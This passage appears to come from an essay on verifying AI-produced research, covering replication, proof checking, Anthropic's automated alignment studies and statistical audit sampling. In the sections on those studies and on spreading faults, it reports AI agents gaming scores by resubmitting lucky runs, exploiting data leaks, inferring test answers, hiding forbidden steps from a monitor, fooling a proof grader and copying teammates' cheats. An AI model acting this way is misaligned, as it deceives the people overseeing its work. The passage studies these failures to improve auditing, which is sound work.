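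PaperBench (Starace and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) is harder because the agent receives only the paper and must write the code itself. In the original tests, in early 2025, the best agent earned 21 per cent of the marks on 20 machine-learning papers. That score is a poor guide to today's systems, some of which routinely improve on the results of recent papers. Writing a program from scratch is also a better check than rerunning the original, because the new program probably won't contain the same bug unless the same model wrote both.

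The largest effort so far comes from economics. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model work through the published data and code for 4,452 articles from five journals. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78 per cent) of the articles or their appendices. For 496 articles, it also found a way to make a calculation more than ten times faster without losing accuracy.

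The 78 per cent figure is probably less serious than it sounds. A discrepancy might be a rounding error in an appendix, and the model might occasionally have made the mistake itself. Gay and colleagues found that economics papers were more reproducible than those in most other fields, which would be odd if three-quarters of them had serious errors. Still, three researchers have now rerun thousands of papers, which no journal could have afforded to do a few years ago.

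### What a perfect reproduction can hide

Rerunning a program shows that it produced the reported number, but not that it measured the right thing. In the AI Scientist's workshop paper, more than half of the test set overlapped with the training set. Rerunning the code would have drawn questions from the same small set of sums, producing a similar overlap and much the same accuracy.

A simple formula shows how large the error can be. Suppose a model answers a share *a* of new questions correctly, and has memorised the answers to every question in its training data. If a share *L* of the test questions leaked into the training data, its measured accuracy is

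*L* + (1 − *L*) × *a*

With *L* at 57 per cent and *a* at 20 per cent, the measured accuracy is about 66 per cent. Every faithful rerun will give the same figure, while a test on new questions will give about 20 per cent, so reproducing the result, however many times, does not correct the published figure.

Rerunning a procedure also repeats any fault in it. If a system chose its method by looking at the test scores, rerunning that method on the same test will reproduce its lucky score. If the code applies a penalty to the wrong part of a network, it will do so again. A person or AI agent reading the code might notice these faults, but only if they are looking for them, which the instruction to check whether the numbers match doesn't require.

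Reproduction is still worth doing because it quickly exposes invented tables, copying errors and results that depend on an unrecorded step. For a pipeline that produces thousands of papers, it could be an inexpensive first check that every paper must pass.

### Repeating the study

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, published the best-known attempt to measure how often results replicate. They repeated 100 psychology studies from three leading journals. Of the original studies, 97 per cent had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36 per cent of the replications found one. On average, the effects in the replications were about half as large as in the original studies.

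The SCORE project, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, has since covered a wider range of fields. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals, covering subjects such as economics, education and political science as well as psychology. Other researchers reviewed each replication plan before the work began. The replications supported 55.1 per cent of the claims and, counting each paper equally, 49.3 per cent of the papers. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

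All these papers had appeared in well-known journals, and the replications were usually large enough to detect an effect of the original size. But the half that failed to replicate may still include sound papers, because a real effect may depend on the time or place of the original study. Tyner and colleagues also selected only positive results to replicate, and some of these will have been overestimates that arose by chance in sound papers.

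The success rate also depends heavily on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures and got rates from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. In *Evaluation of replication success*, López-Nicolás (2026) simulated studies like those in SCORE and concluded that one original study and one replication often don't contain enough information to settle whether a claim is true. The blog post *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* argues that it is unclear why 55 per cent should count as low, because nobody has established what the rate ought to be, and a field where every finding replicated might be studying only safe questions.

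These are good reasons not to use the replication rate to measure how much science is wrong. But for an individual result, a successful replication is much stronger evidence than acceptance by reviewers. Suppose a replication has a 90 per cent chance of finding an effect that is real. If the effect isn't real, the usual statistical threshold still gives the replication a 2.5 per cent chance of finding one in the same direction as the original. A successful replication is then 36 times as likely if the effect is real as if it isn't (a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.025).

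| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability if it started at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance by a human committee | 2.8 | 24% |
| Successful replication, 50% chance of detecting a real effect | 20 | 69% |
| Successful replication, 90% chance of detecting a real effect | 36 | 80% |

With the stronger design, a failed replication would also be informative, lowering the probability that an effect is real from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent.

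The calculation assumes that only chance can produce a false success. But replicators who copy a flawed design will often get the same false result. Suppose an automated alignment researcher tests a model's honesty with questions worded like an exam, and the model behaves well because it recognises them as a test. A second team that writes new questions in the same style will probably see the same good behaviour. Even with different questions, models and researchers, the conclusion about ordinary use would still be wrong. A replication is most useful when it changes the part of the study that might be at fault, but someone must first guess which part that is.

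Machine-learning researchers can often make such a change in a few days by using a different model or dataset. Several teams have done this with alignment methods that AI systems proposed.

### Ideas that looked good until somebody tried them

Reviewers sometimes approve an idea before anyone has done the work, as funding agencies do. Automated pipelines rely heavily on such judgements because they generate many more ideas than they can test. In 2024 Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked specialists in language technology to rate research ideas without telling them whether a person or an AI system had written each one. The specialists rated the AI system's ideas as more novel than those of human experts.

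The same researchers then tested whether the ideas worked. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), they recruited 43 experts and randomly assigned each an idea from one of the two sources. Each expert spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a four-page paper about the results. Other specialists reviewed these papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

Scores for the AI system's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, excitement and expected or actual effectiveness. The AI system's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. Because the assignment was random and people carried out all the ideas, the difference is unlikely to be due to weak programming by an AI system or a better team on the human side.

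The ideas came from a model that is now very old, so the study is more useful as evidence about reviewers than about how good AI ideas are in late 2026. Reviewers had liked something in the AI system's proposals that the experiments did not bear out, and had found less of it in the human ones. Perhaps human experts discard the versions of a project that obviously wouldn't work before they propose it, and reviewers have come to rely on that without noticing. The final scores also came from reviewers who read a paper, so even this study didn't establish which results were correct. But those reviewers could see experimental results, and that alone changed the ranking.

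### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers a much stricter check. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which together solved or made progress on 372 problems. The Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a proof checker. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules.

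When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement it proves is a theorem, no matter who wrote the proof. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The model made progress on roughly one in eleven. If these had been experiments, a reader would need to know about the failures to judge whether the reported successes were luck, but the number of failed attempts has no bearing on whether a proof is correct.

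The manuscripts without such code still depend on readers to find errors. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 a day after posting them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. The error rate is low so far and the correction was quick, but mathematicians will need a long time to read several hundred papers closely. A wrong sign is also a mistake that a tired referee could easily miss and a proof checker would catch.

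After Lean has checked a proof, people still have to make sure that the formal statement means what the paper claims. A translation into code might accidentally add an assumption, or define a term so narrowly that the theorem becomes trivial. Checking the statement is usually far easier than checking the proof, because the statement and its definitions may fill a page while the proof fills a hundred. But a definition can still be subtly wrong, and Lean won't detect that. People also have to judge whether the result is new and whether it matters, because Lean can't check either.

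Matching a formal statement to its intended meaning is harder in alignment research than in mathematics, because there is no agreed formal definition of honesty or scheming. Researchers could prove that an agent of a certain kind never resists being switched off, and Lean could verify every step of the proof. But the theorem would apply to a trained language model only if the model were that kind of agent, which researchers would have to determine by experiment.

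## How automated alignment results fared when retested

No proof checker can confirm that a training method makes a language model more honest, so researchers have to retest the method under new conditions. Anthropic published two studies in 2026 in which automated alignment researchers developed methods and people then retested some of them. In both studies, the agents worked towards numerical scores.

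### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Weak-to-strong supervision imitates this problem with two existing models. Researchers train a weak model on a task and have it label new examples, then train a stronger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. The strong model might copy the weak model's mistakes, but it may already have learned enough to do better than the weak model. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, found that the strong model consistently did better across 21 language datasets, although most of the refinements the group tried didn't help.

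Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to AI agents. The models' task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 80 per cent, a student that reaches 70 per cent has a PGR of 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

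Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, about 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. Each copy was given a different, deliberately vague starting direction, and the copies shared their findings and code. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. In the example above, these two scores would correspond to 64.6 and 79.4 per cent accuracy.

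The conditions of the comparison favoured the agents. The two people only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and start from the people's code. The agents could also submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, so some of the 0.97 score may be luck.

Someone who read only this result would reasonably have concluded that the agents had almost solved weak-to-strong supervision, at least for small models, and that Anthropic could start using the method. A reviewer would have found little to object to, because Wen and colleagues used several baselines, kept the correct labels out of the agents' workspaces, and tested the methods partly on data from sources the models hadn't trained on.

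### The same methods on other tasks

Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, judging whether answers to mathematics problems and pieces of code were correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter still about double the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code. A reader who knew that this method worked for chat and mathematics would have had good reason to expect it to work for code.

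In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, one of the agents' methods improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. According to Wen and colleagues' technical report, this method had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. Anthropic's summary instead describes it as the agents' most effective method, which had a PGR of 0.97, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats this. A reader of the summary would conclude that the 0.97 method had failed on a production model, but the technical report describes no such test.

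The failed trial is also weak evidence against automated research, because Wen and colleagues tried only one idea and one simple method of extracting the strong model's preferences. They suspect a better method might have worked. They also think the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given.

Three of the five retests showed clear gains, one showed harm, and one showed no detectable effect. That is respectable for a week's work, but much less impressive than the original score of 0.97. Rerunning the original code on the chat data would presumably have given a score close to 0.97 again without revealing any of these limits.

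The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics and coding, some used patterns in the data that gave away the answers, so they didn't need the weak teacher. Others kept the luckiest of many runs, or worked out some of the test answers from the scoring server's replies. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked one, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries.

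Some of the shortcuts even worked on test data from a different distribution. Researchers use such data to catch methods that fit the training data too closely, but here the harder questions had the same giveaway patterns as the easier ones. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing automated methods on entirely new datasets.

### Ten alignment failures

The second study, published by Chen and colleagues in August 2026, put this recommendation into practice. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on each of ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it is processing. The agents proposed ways to train a small open model, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one high-end chip.

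Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. Its overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. For example, a method that closed 90, 90 and 10 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks would average 63 per cent but have a geometric mean of 43 per cent. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero overall.

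The agents' best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each proposal, and Chen and colleagues carried out the training. The best automated method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

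Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the people never saw a score and couldn't revise their proposals. On three of the seven failures, no human proposal both passed the capability tests and scored above zero. Scores were combined with a geometric mean, so a zero on one benchmark can make the whole score zero, and one round of revision might have made a large difference. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If luck varied the scores independently with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 150 equally good methods would score about 8 points above their average.

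According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception and people closed 20 per cent. But the agents' figure averages the best methods from several runs, while the human figure averages all six proposals. The agents' best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. Both had the same central idea, training the model to give the same answer with or without pressure.

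### Which check catches which fault

Chen and colleagues used six main checks, and each addresses a different way in which a good score could mislead.

The frozen method paper prevents an agent from inventing a theory afterwards to fit its results. It doesn't stop an agent from trying 150 methods and highlighting the luckiest, but it leaves a record of the other attempts.

An AI monitor compared the code with the paper, which addresses faults like the misplaced penalty in the AI Scientist's workshop paper. It also rejected a method if the paper left out anything another researcher would need to repeat the work. Another monitor checked that the program didn't train on benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model. If an agent edited the code after approval, it had to resubmit it for approval.

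A hidden benchmark for each failure tested whether a method had merely learned the quirks of the benchmarks the agents could optimise against. The agents never saw the hidden benchmark or learned its name, and the operating system blocked their access to its data. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. In a few cases the test was fairly mild. For power seeking, for example, it was a set of new games from a collection the agents were already using.

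Chen and colleagues also measured what happens when agents optimise for just one benchmark. On prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. On two held-out benchmarks it closed 2.0 per cent and −11.9 per cent, so it made the model worse on one of them. They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team working on a different benchmark. Every team improved its own score, but the winning methods' average change on held-out benchmarks was close to zero. If a paper had reported only the score on the benchmark used for optimisation, the improvement on that test would have been real, but readers would not have known that the behaviour it was supposed to measure had barely improved.

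The capability tests are meant to detect methods that make a model safer by making it less useful. They cover general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. A method failed only if the model's score fell below its original level by more than sampling error could explain, which at these sample sizes meant a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues therefore say that passing rules out a collapse but not a smaller loss.

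There was probably a smaller loss in instruction following, where scores fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in half of them. No single drop was large enough to fail the test, but if the methods had no effect, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in 1,000 times (0.5¹⁰). That calculation assumes the runs were independent, but they all used the same 200 questions, so the true probability is higher. Even so, ten drops that each pass the test can together be fairly good evidence of harm.

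A model can also score better on safety by refusing more requests. In a separate week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the agents tried to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once, and the system rejected any method that made the model refuse more harmless requests. The highest-scoring method reached 48.0 but failed this check, and the best method that passed scored 21.6. Without the check, Chen and colleagues would have reported a score more than twice as high.

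A model may do well on a benchmark because it has learned to recognise the questions, so the team also ran open-ended audits with Petri. In these audits, one AI system invents new situations and converses with the model, then an AI judge rates the model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Models trained with the selected methods did better than the untrained model on almost every type of failure and conversation length. The audits are stronger evidence than the benchmark scores because nobody had used them to choose the methods.

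For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from lower down the rankings. Lower ratings are safer.

| Method's position in the benchmark ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The method near the bottom of the deception ranking had improved the benchmark score slightly but made the model more deceptive in conversation. Methods near the middle did about as well in the audits as the top-ranked ones, so the agents' later progress on the benchmarks may have made little difference to behaviour outside them. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, so they treat this as an open question. Still, these results are a good reason not to assume that a method with twice the benchmark score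 is twice as good.

Finally, the team applied the selected methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger, to check whether they worked only because of some weakness in small models. The gains persisted on the hidden benchmarks and mostly in the audits. But the original models had only two to seven billion parameters, so these tests give limited evidence about the much larger models that companies sell.

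### A trial on Claude itself

An early trial was closer to how such research would be used in practice. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix the same ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 on a general index. This version had received some training on alignment data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method.

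The system tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus 4.8. This is encouraging for the idea of using one model to align a stronger successor. The trial also had some sensible safeguards, as the system rejected solutions that made any of the ten failures significantly worse, increased refusals of harmless requests, or made the model more likely to notice that it was being tested.

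The comparison with the released model is less impressive than it looks. The 65 per cent comes from the Petri audit on which Sonnet 5 was trying to improve its score, so it isn't an independent check like the audits in the main study. Anthropic's normal training also has to deal with many problems besides these ten, which naturally takes more data. This weakens the claim in Anthropic's summary that the new solution is roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's own procedure. The paper instead compares the number of examples with two published procedures for other companies' models, and finds a difference of 100 to 1,000 times. It also cautions that the result doesn't directly apply to overall alignment.

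### Cheating, and what the monitor could miss

After each run, AI monitors checked the agents' records, including their written reasoning, for cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each suspicious case in full and confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. None of the 39 was among those that Chen and colleagues reported as the best method for each failure.

In 26 of the 39 cases, an agent resubmitted a model it had already tested to try to get a higher score by chance. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight the agent tried to hide a forbidden step from the monitor that approved its code. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three in its ranking, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked well.

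The 2.4 per cent covers only detected cheating, and Chen and colleagues don't report how much their monitor misses. There were about 49 cases if it catches 80 per cent of them, and 78 if it catches half. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of them, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not. The agents in this study also weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

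A more basic problem is that Opus 4.8 was both the researcher and the final judge of cheating. Another Claude model ran the Petri audits and rated the results. If Claude models tend to overlook the same fault, such as an unrealistic scenario that makes good behaviour easy, the researcher could introduce it and it could pass every later check. This can't explain all the gains, because some benchmarks use fixed rules instead of an AI judge. Repeating the audits with another company's model, and having people read a sample of the conversations, would help show how much this problem affected the results.

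The checks also can't cover failures that nobody knows how to measure yet. Some failures may be too rare in today's models for anyone to have written a benchmark, and others may appear only in more capable models. These cases most worry Bowkis and colleagues, because someone would have to judge the work without a reliable score. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict new failures from those of earlier generations, but they haven't tested this. Some failures may also emerge only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each experiment too slow for the agents to try hundreds of methods.

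They also did not test whether the improvements survive further training. Developers often use reinforcement learning to make a model better at other tasks, such as programming. A model that has learned to admit uncertainty might stop doing so if this later training rewards confident answers. The most direct test would be to train the model further and then repeat the same benchmarks and audits.

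Chen and colleagues called the blog version of their study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title describes the evidence better because it drops "Reliably" and specifies "Well-characterized" failures.

### Similar agents outside Anthropic

Anthropic has released the code for both studies, so other groups can repeat them. The closest outside evidence comes from similar agents working on different problems. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by researchers at Arcadia Impact, describes three runs, each with four to six Claude agents that could see one another's work and scores. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions.

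In the first run, the agents had to teach a model some invented concepts without damaging its other abilities. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge, who knew the task well, reported that the run had gone well. The team then copied some of the agents' conversations partway through and asked the copied agents what they were trying to do. One agent had started optimising directly against the test score that was supposed to be held out. Another had submitted more than ten nearly identical versions to exploit noise in the scoring. These tricks didn't spoil the overall result, but the researcher had missed them despite having full access to the records.

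The third run went much worse. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post defending a particular claim about AI safety researchers, and AI judges scored the drafts. The same text could receive 5.75 on one attempt and 3.0 on another. The agents soon noticed this and kept resubmitting the same draft in the hope of a better score. The researchers told them to try something new, but they later resumed resubmitting. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The team notes that telling the agents which conclusion to defend may have encouraged this behaviour.

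The second run was the most successful, apparently because its scoring system soon stopped measuring progress. The agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. They reached the highest possible score almost immediately, so they designed harder tests for themselves and eventually produced a correct and useful result.

The team repeated the second and third runs with some changes, including a different Claude model for the third. The agents followed much the same strategies and made much the same mistakes. This makes the runs reproducible, but it also means a repeat with another Claude model may not be much of an independent check.

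The agents in Anthropic's studies had a score to guide them, and results are weaker when there isn't one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the Princeton "shadow evaluation", in which researchers rejected two AI-written papers on their own research questions. The main agent used Opus 4.8, the model that outperformed the human proposals in Chen and colleagues' study. On both papers, the agent gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of its budget for model use unspent.

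AI reviewers had warned the agent about many of the faults that the human experts later found, but it usually added caveats to the paper instead of designing a better experiment. The experts knew that an AI system had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a different agent system, nearly all the same failures appeared.

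## How much assurance audit sampling gives

A thorough audit of one result can take days, and automated researchers produce thousands of results. The agents in Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures tested 1,601 methods. If a careful audit took ten hours, one person working full time would need about nine years to audit them all. A developer that wants careful audits therefore has to use audit sampling, which means auditing a randomly chosen part of the work and using the results to draw conclusions about the rest.

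Other fields have long relied on audit sampling. A company's auditors can't trace every payment back to an invoice, so they trace the largest payments and a sample of the others, and use the errors they find to estimate how wrong the accounts could be. In the 1920s Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories, worked out rules for accepting or rejecting a whole batch of parts after inspecting a few. Manufacturers have to sample when the test destroys the product, as it does with ammunition.

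Several US states, starting with Colorado, run risk-limiting audits of their elections. Officials check randomly drawn paper ballots against the reported result until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they never get it, they count every ballot by hand. The "risk limit" is the largest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong winner. But officials can nearly always read a ballot correctly, whereas someone auditing research may examine a fault and not recognize it.

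### The chance of finding a fault

Suppose that a share *p* of a pipeline's results are faulty, and that an auditor who examines a faulty result notices the fault with probability *s*, the auditor's sensitivity. An audit of one randomly chosen result uncovers a fault with probability *ps*, because the result has to be faulty and the auditor has to notice. It uncovers nothing with probability 1 − *ps*. If the auditor examines *n* results, and they are independent of one another, the chance of finding nothing in any of them is (1 − *ps*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one fault is therefore

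1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ

Setting this to 95 per cent and solving for *n* gives the number of audits needed. The right-hand column uses a sensitivity of 30 per cent, roughly the share of planted errors that medical reviewers caught.

| Share of results that are faulty | Audits needed, perfect auditor | Audits needed, 70% sensitivity | Audits needed, 30% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 85 | 199 |
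| 1% | 299 | 427 | 998 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,279 | 9,985 |

The number of audits needed is close to 3/(*ps*), where *p* is the fault rate and *s* is the auditor's sensitivity, so an auditor who is half as sensitive has to do twice as many. Slower audits can therefore take less time in total if they catch more faults. At a 1 per cent fault rate, 998 ten-hour audits take 9,980 hours. If doubling the time per audit raised sensitivity from 30 to 70 per cent, 427 audits would be enough, taking 8,540 hours.

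The formula leaves out the time spent investigating false alarms, which with some AI auditors could be longer than the audits themselves.

### What a clean sample permits

Suppose auditors examine 300 results and find no faults. If they catch every fault in the sample, a fault rate of 1 per cent would have led them to find at least one about 95 per cent of the time. The developer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of all the results are faulty. If the auditors catch only 30 per cent of faults, the same clean sample rules out only fault rates above about 3.3 per cent. In a pipeline with 10,000 results, the upper limit is about 100 faulty results if the auditors catch every fault and about 330 if they catch 30 per cent.

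A 95 per cent confidence limit describes how often the sampling method would set a limit below the true fault rate. The probability that a particular system's fault rate is below its limit also depends on what people knew about the system beforehand, so it need not be 95 per cent.

A clean sample of 300 gives nearly the same limit on the fault rate, about 1 per cent, for 10,000 results as for a million. That limit allows up to 100 faulty results in the smaller pipeline and 10,000 in the larger, so a developer whose pipeline grows a hundredfold can keep reporting the same limit while the possible number of faults also grows a hundredfold.

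If perfect auditors find three faults in 300 results, the best estimate of the fault rate is 1 per cent, with a 95 per cent upper limit of about 2.6 per cent. If the auditors catch only 30 per cent of faults, the estimate rises to 3.3 per cent and the limit to 8.6 per cent. Correcting the three faults hardly helps, because even at a fault rate of 1 per cent, a pipeline of 10,000 results would still contain about 97 others. Some of Dodge and Romig's sampling plans dealt with this by requiring inspectors to check the entire batch when a sample failed.

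### Measuring what auditors miss

All of these limits depend on the auditors' sensitivity, which the audits don't measure. One way to estimate it is for someone outside the audit team to plant 50 results with known faults among those the auditors will examine, keep a sealed list of them, and remove them afterwards. If the auditors find 15 of the 50, their estimated sensitivity is 30 per cent. Because 50 is a fairly small sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, running from about 19 to 44 per cent. After 300 clean audits, the upper limit on the fault rate could therefore be between 2.3 and 5.2 per cent, and a cautious developer would quote the higher figure.

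Planting flawed results also helps keep auditors alert. Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray scans, partly because screeners who almost never see a real weapon may stop looking carefully. An auditor who has read 200 sound results in a row probably has the same problem.

But the planted faults have to resemble the real ones. Suppose auditors notice 90 per cent of leaked test questions but only 10 per cent of cases where a model could tell that it was being tested. A developer who plants equal numbers of each will measure a sensitivity of 50 per cent. If nine in ten real faults are the kind that is harder to notice, the true sensitivity is 18 per cent, and the upper limit on the fault rate after 300 clean audits is 5.5 per cent instead of 2.0. Reporting a separate limit for each kind of fault avoids this mistake.

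Two auditors can examine the same results independently, and the overlap between the faults they find can be used to estimate the total number of faults. This doesn't require anyone to invent faults. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and counting how many marked ones turn up in the next catch.

Suppose that Alice finds 20 faults and Bob finds 15, and that 10 of these are the same. Bob found 10 of Alice's 20, which suggests that he notices about half of all faults. If his 15 are half of the total, there are about 30:

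total ≈ (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Alice and Bob together found 25 different faults, so about five remain. This calculation assumes that a fault Alice notices is no easier for Bob to notice than any other. If they tend to miss the same faults, the estimate will be too low.

| Faults in the results | Actual number | Alice finds | Bob finds | Both find | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All visible to both auditors | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 30 |
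| Half invisible to both auditors | 60 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 30 |
| 20 easy and 80 hard | 100 | 26 | 26 | 17 | 40 |

Where half the faults are invisible to both Alice and Bob, their reports are the same as if those faults didn't exist, so the developer can't tell from the reports that any were missed. The bottom row assumes that each notices 90 per cent of the easy faults and 10 per cent of the hard ones. Both mostly find the easy faults, so their overlap is large and the estimate is less than half the true number.

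Two copies of one AI model would therefore be an especially poor pair of auditors, and a person and a model would probably be a better pair. The method can also give too high an estimate. If Alice reads only the code and Bob reads only the data, they may have just three discoveries in common, and the estimate would be 100 even if together they had missed very little.

Planting known faults and comparing auditors' findings partly make up for each other's weaknesses. If auditors agree closely but miss most of the planted faults, they evidently share a blind spot. Good results on both tests still give no assurance about faults that nobody involved can recognise.

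### Faults that come in groups

Auditing several results from one project usually takes less work than auditing the same number from different projects, because the auditor has to learn how the code works only once. But results from one project may share a dataset or a scoring script, so if one result is faulty, the others probably are too. In that case, the twentieth audit in a project adds much less information than the first.

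Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If auditors examine *m* results from each group, and *r* is the correlation between results in the same group, it is

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

The correlation is 0 if belonging to the same group makes no difference, and 1 if every group is either entirely sound or entirely faulty. Dividing the number of audits by the design effect gives roughly the number of independent audits that would be equally informative. With groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so 300 audits are about as informative as 29 independent ones. The table shows what a perfect auditor who found no faults could conclude.

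| Groups audited | Audits per group | Design effect | Equivalent independent audits | 95% upper limit on the fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 1 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 60 | 5 | 3 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 15 | 20 | 10.5 | 29 | 10% |

Spreading the audits across as many projects as possible removes most of the loss, provided that somebody knows which results belong to which group. It can't help a developer whose pipeline has completed only 15 projects and who wants to predict how the next one will go, because even an audit of every result would be based on only 15 cases.

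In a team of AI agents, the groups can form because faults spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this using programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told agents not to write code specially to pass the test, and to report the problem if they couldn't finish honestly. Of the agents that worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Other agents could open a record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw an accepted cheat there, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

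In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. A pipeline that detects bad work but leaves it where other agents can read it may therefore produce more bad work.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one persistent cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the others 2 per cent. Differences between the problems may explain part of this gap. On one problem, cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when honest agents posted no warnings. On another, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so an auditor who sampled only from that problem would have found no cheating.

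Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. Models also differ a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time, so a pipeline built on it might have much less of this problem. Where cheating spreads, an auditor who finds a case should next check the agents that could have seen it. Cases found this way shouldn't count towards the random sample, because the auditor went looking for them.

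Faults can also cluster in time. The technology website tbreak describes a run from the September 2026 paper *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. The agents had genuinely solved 37 problems when one of them found a way to fool the program that graded their proofs. The trick spread through a shared library and helped the agents get the remaining 34 problems marked as solved in 27 minutes. Anyone who checked only the early results would have missed every fake. A random sample of ten from all 71 results would have had a more than 99.9 per cent chance of including at least one.

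### Random and risk-weighted samples

A simple random sample gives every result the same chance of an audit. It is the easiest way to estimate the overall fault rate, but auditors spend most of their time on results that nobody will use. If a pipeline has produced 10,000 results and a safety assessment relies on 200 of them, a random sample of 300 will include only about six of the 200.

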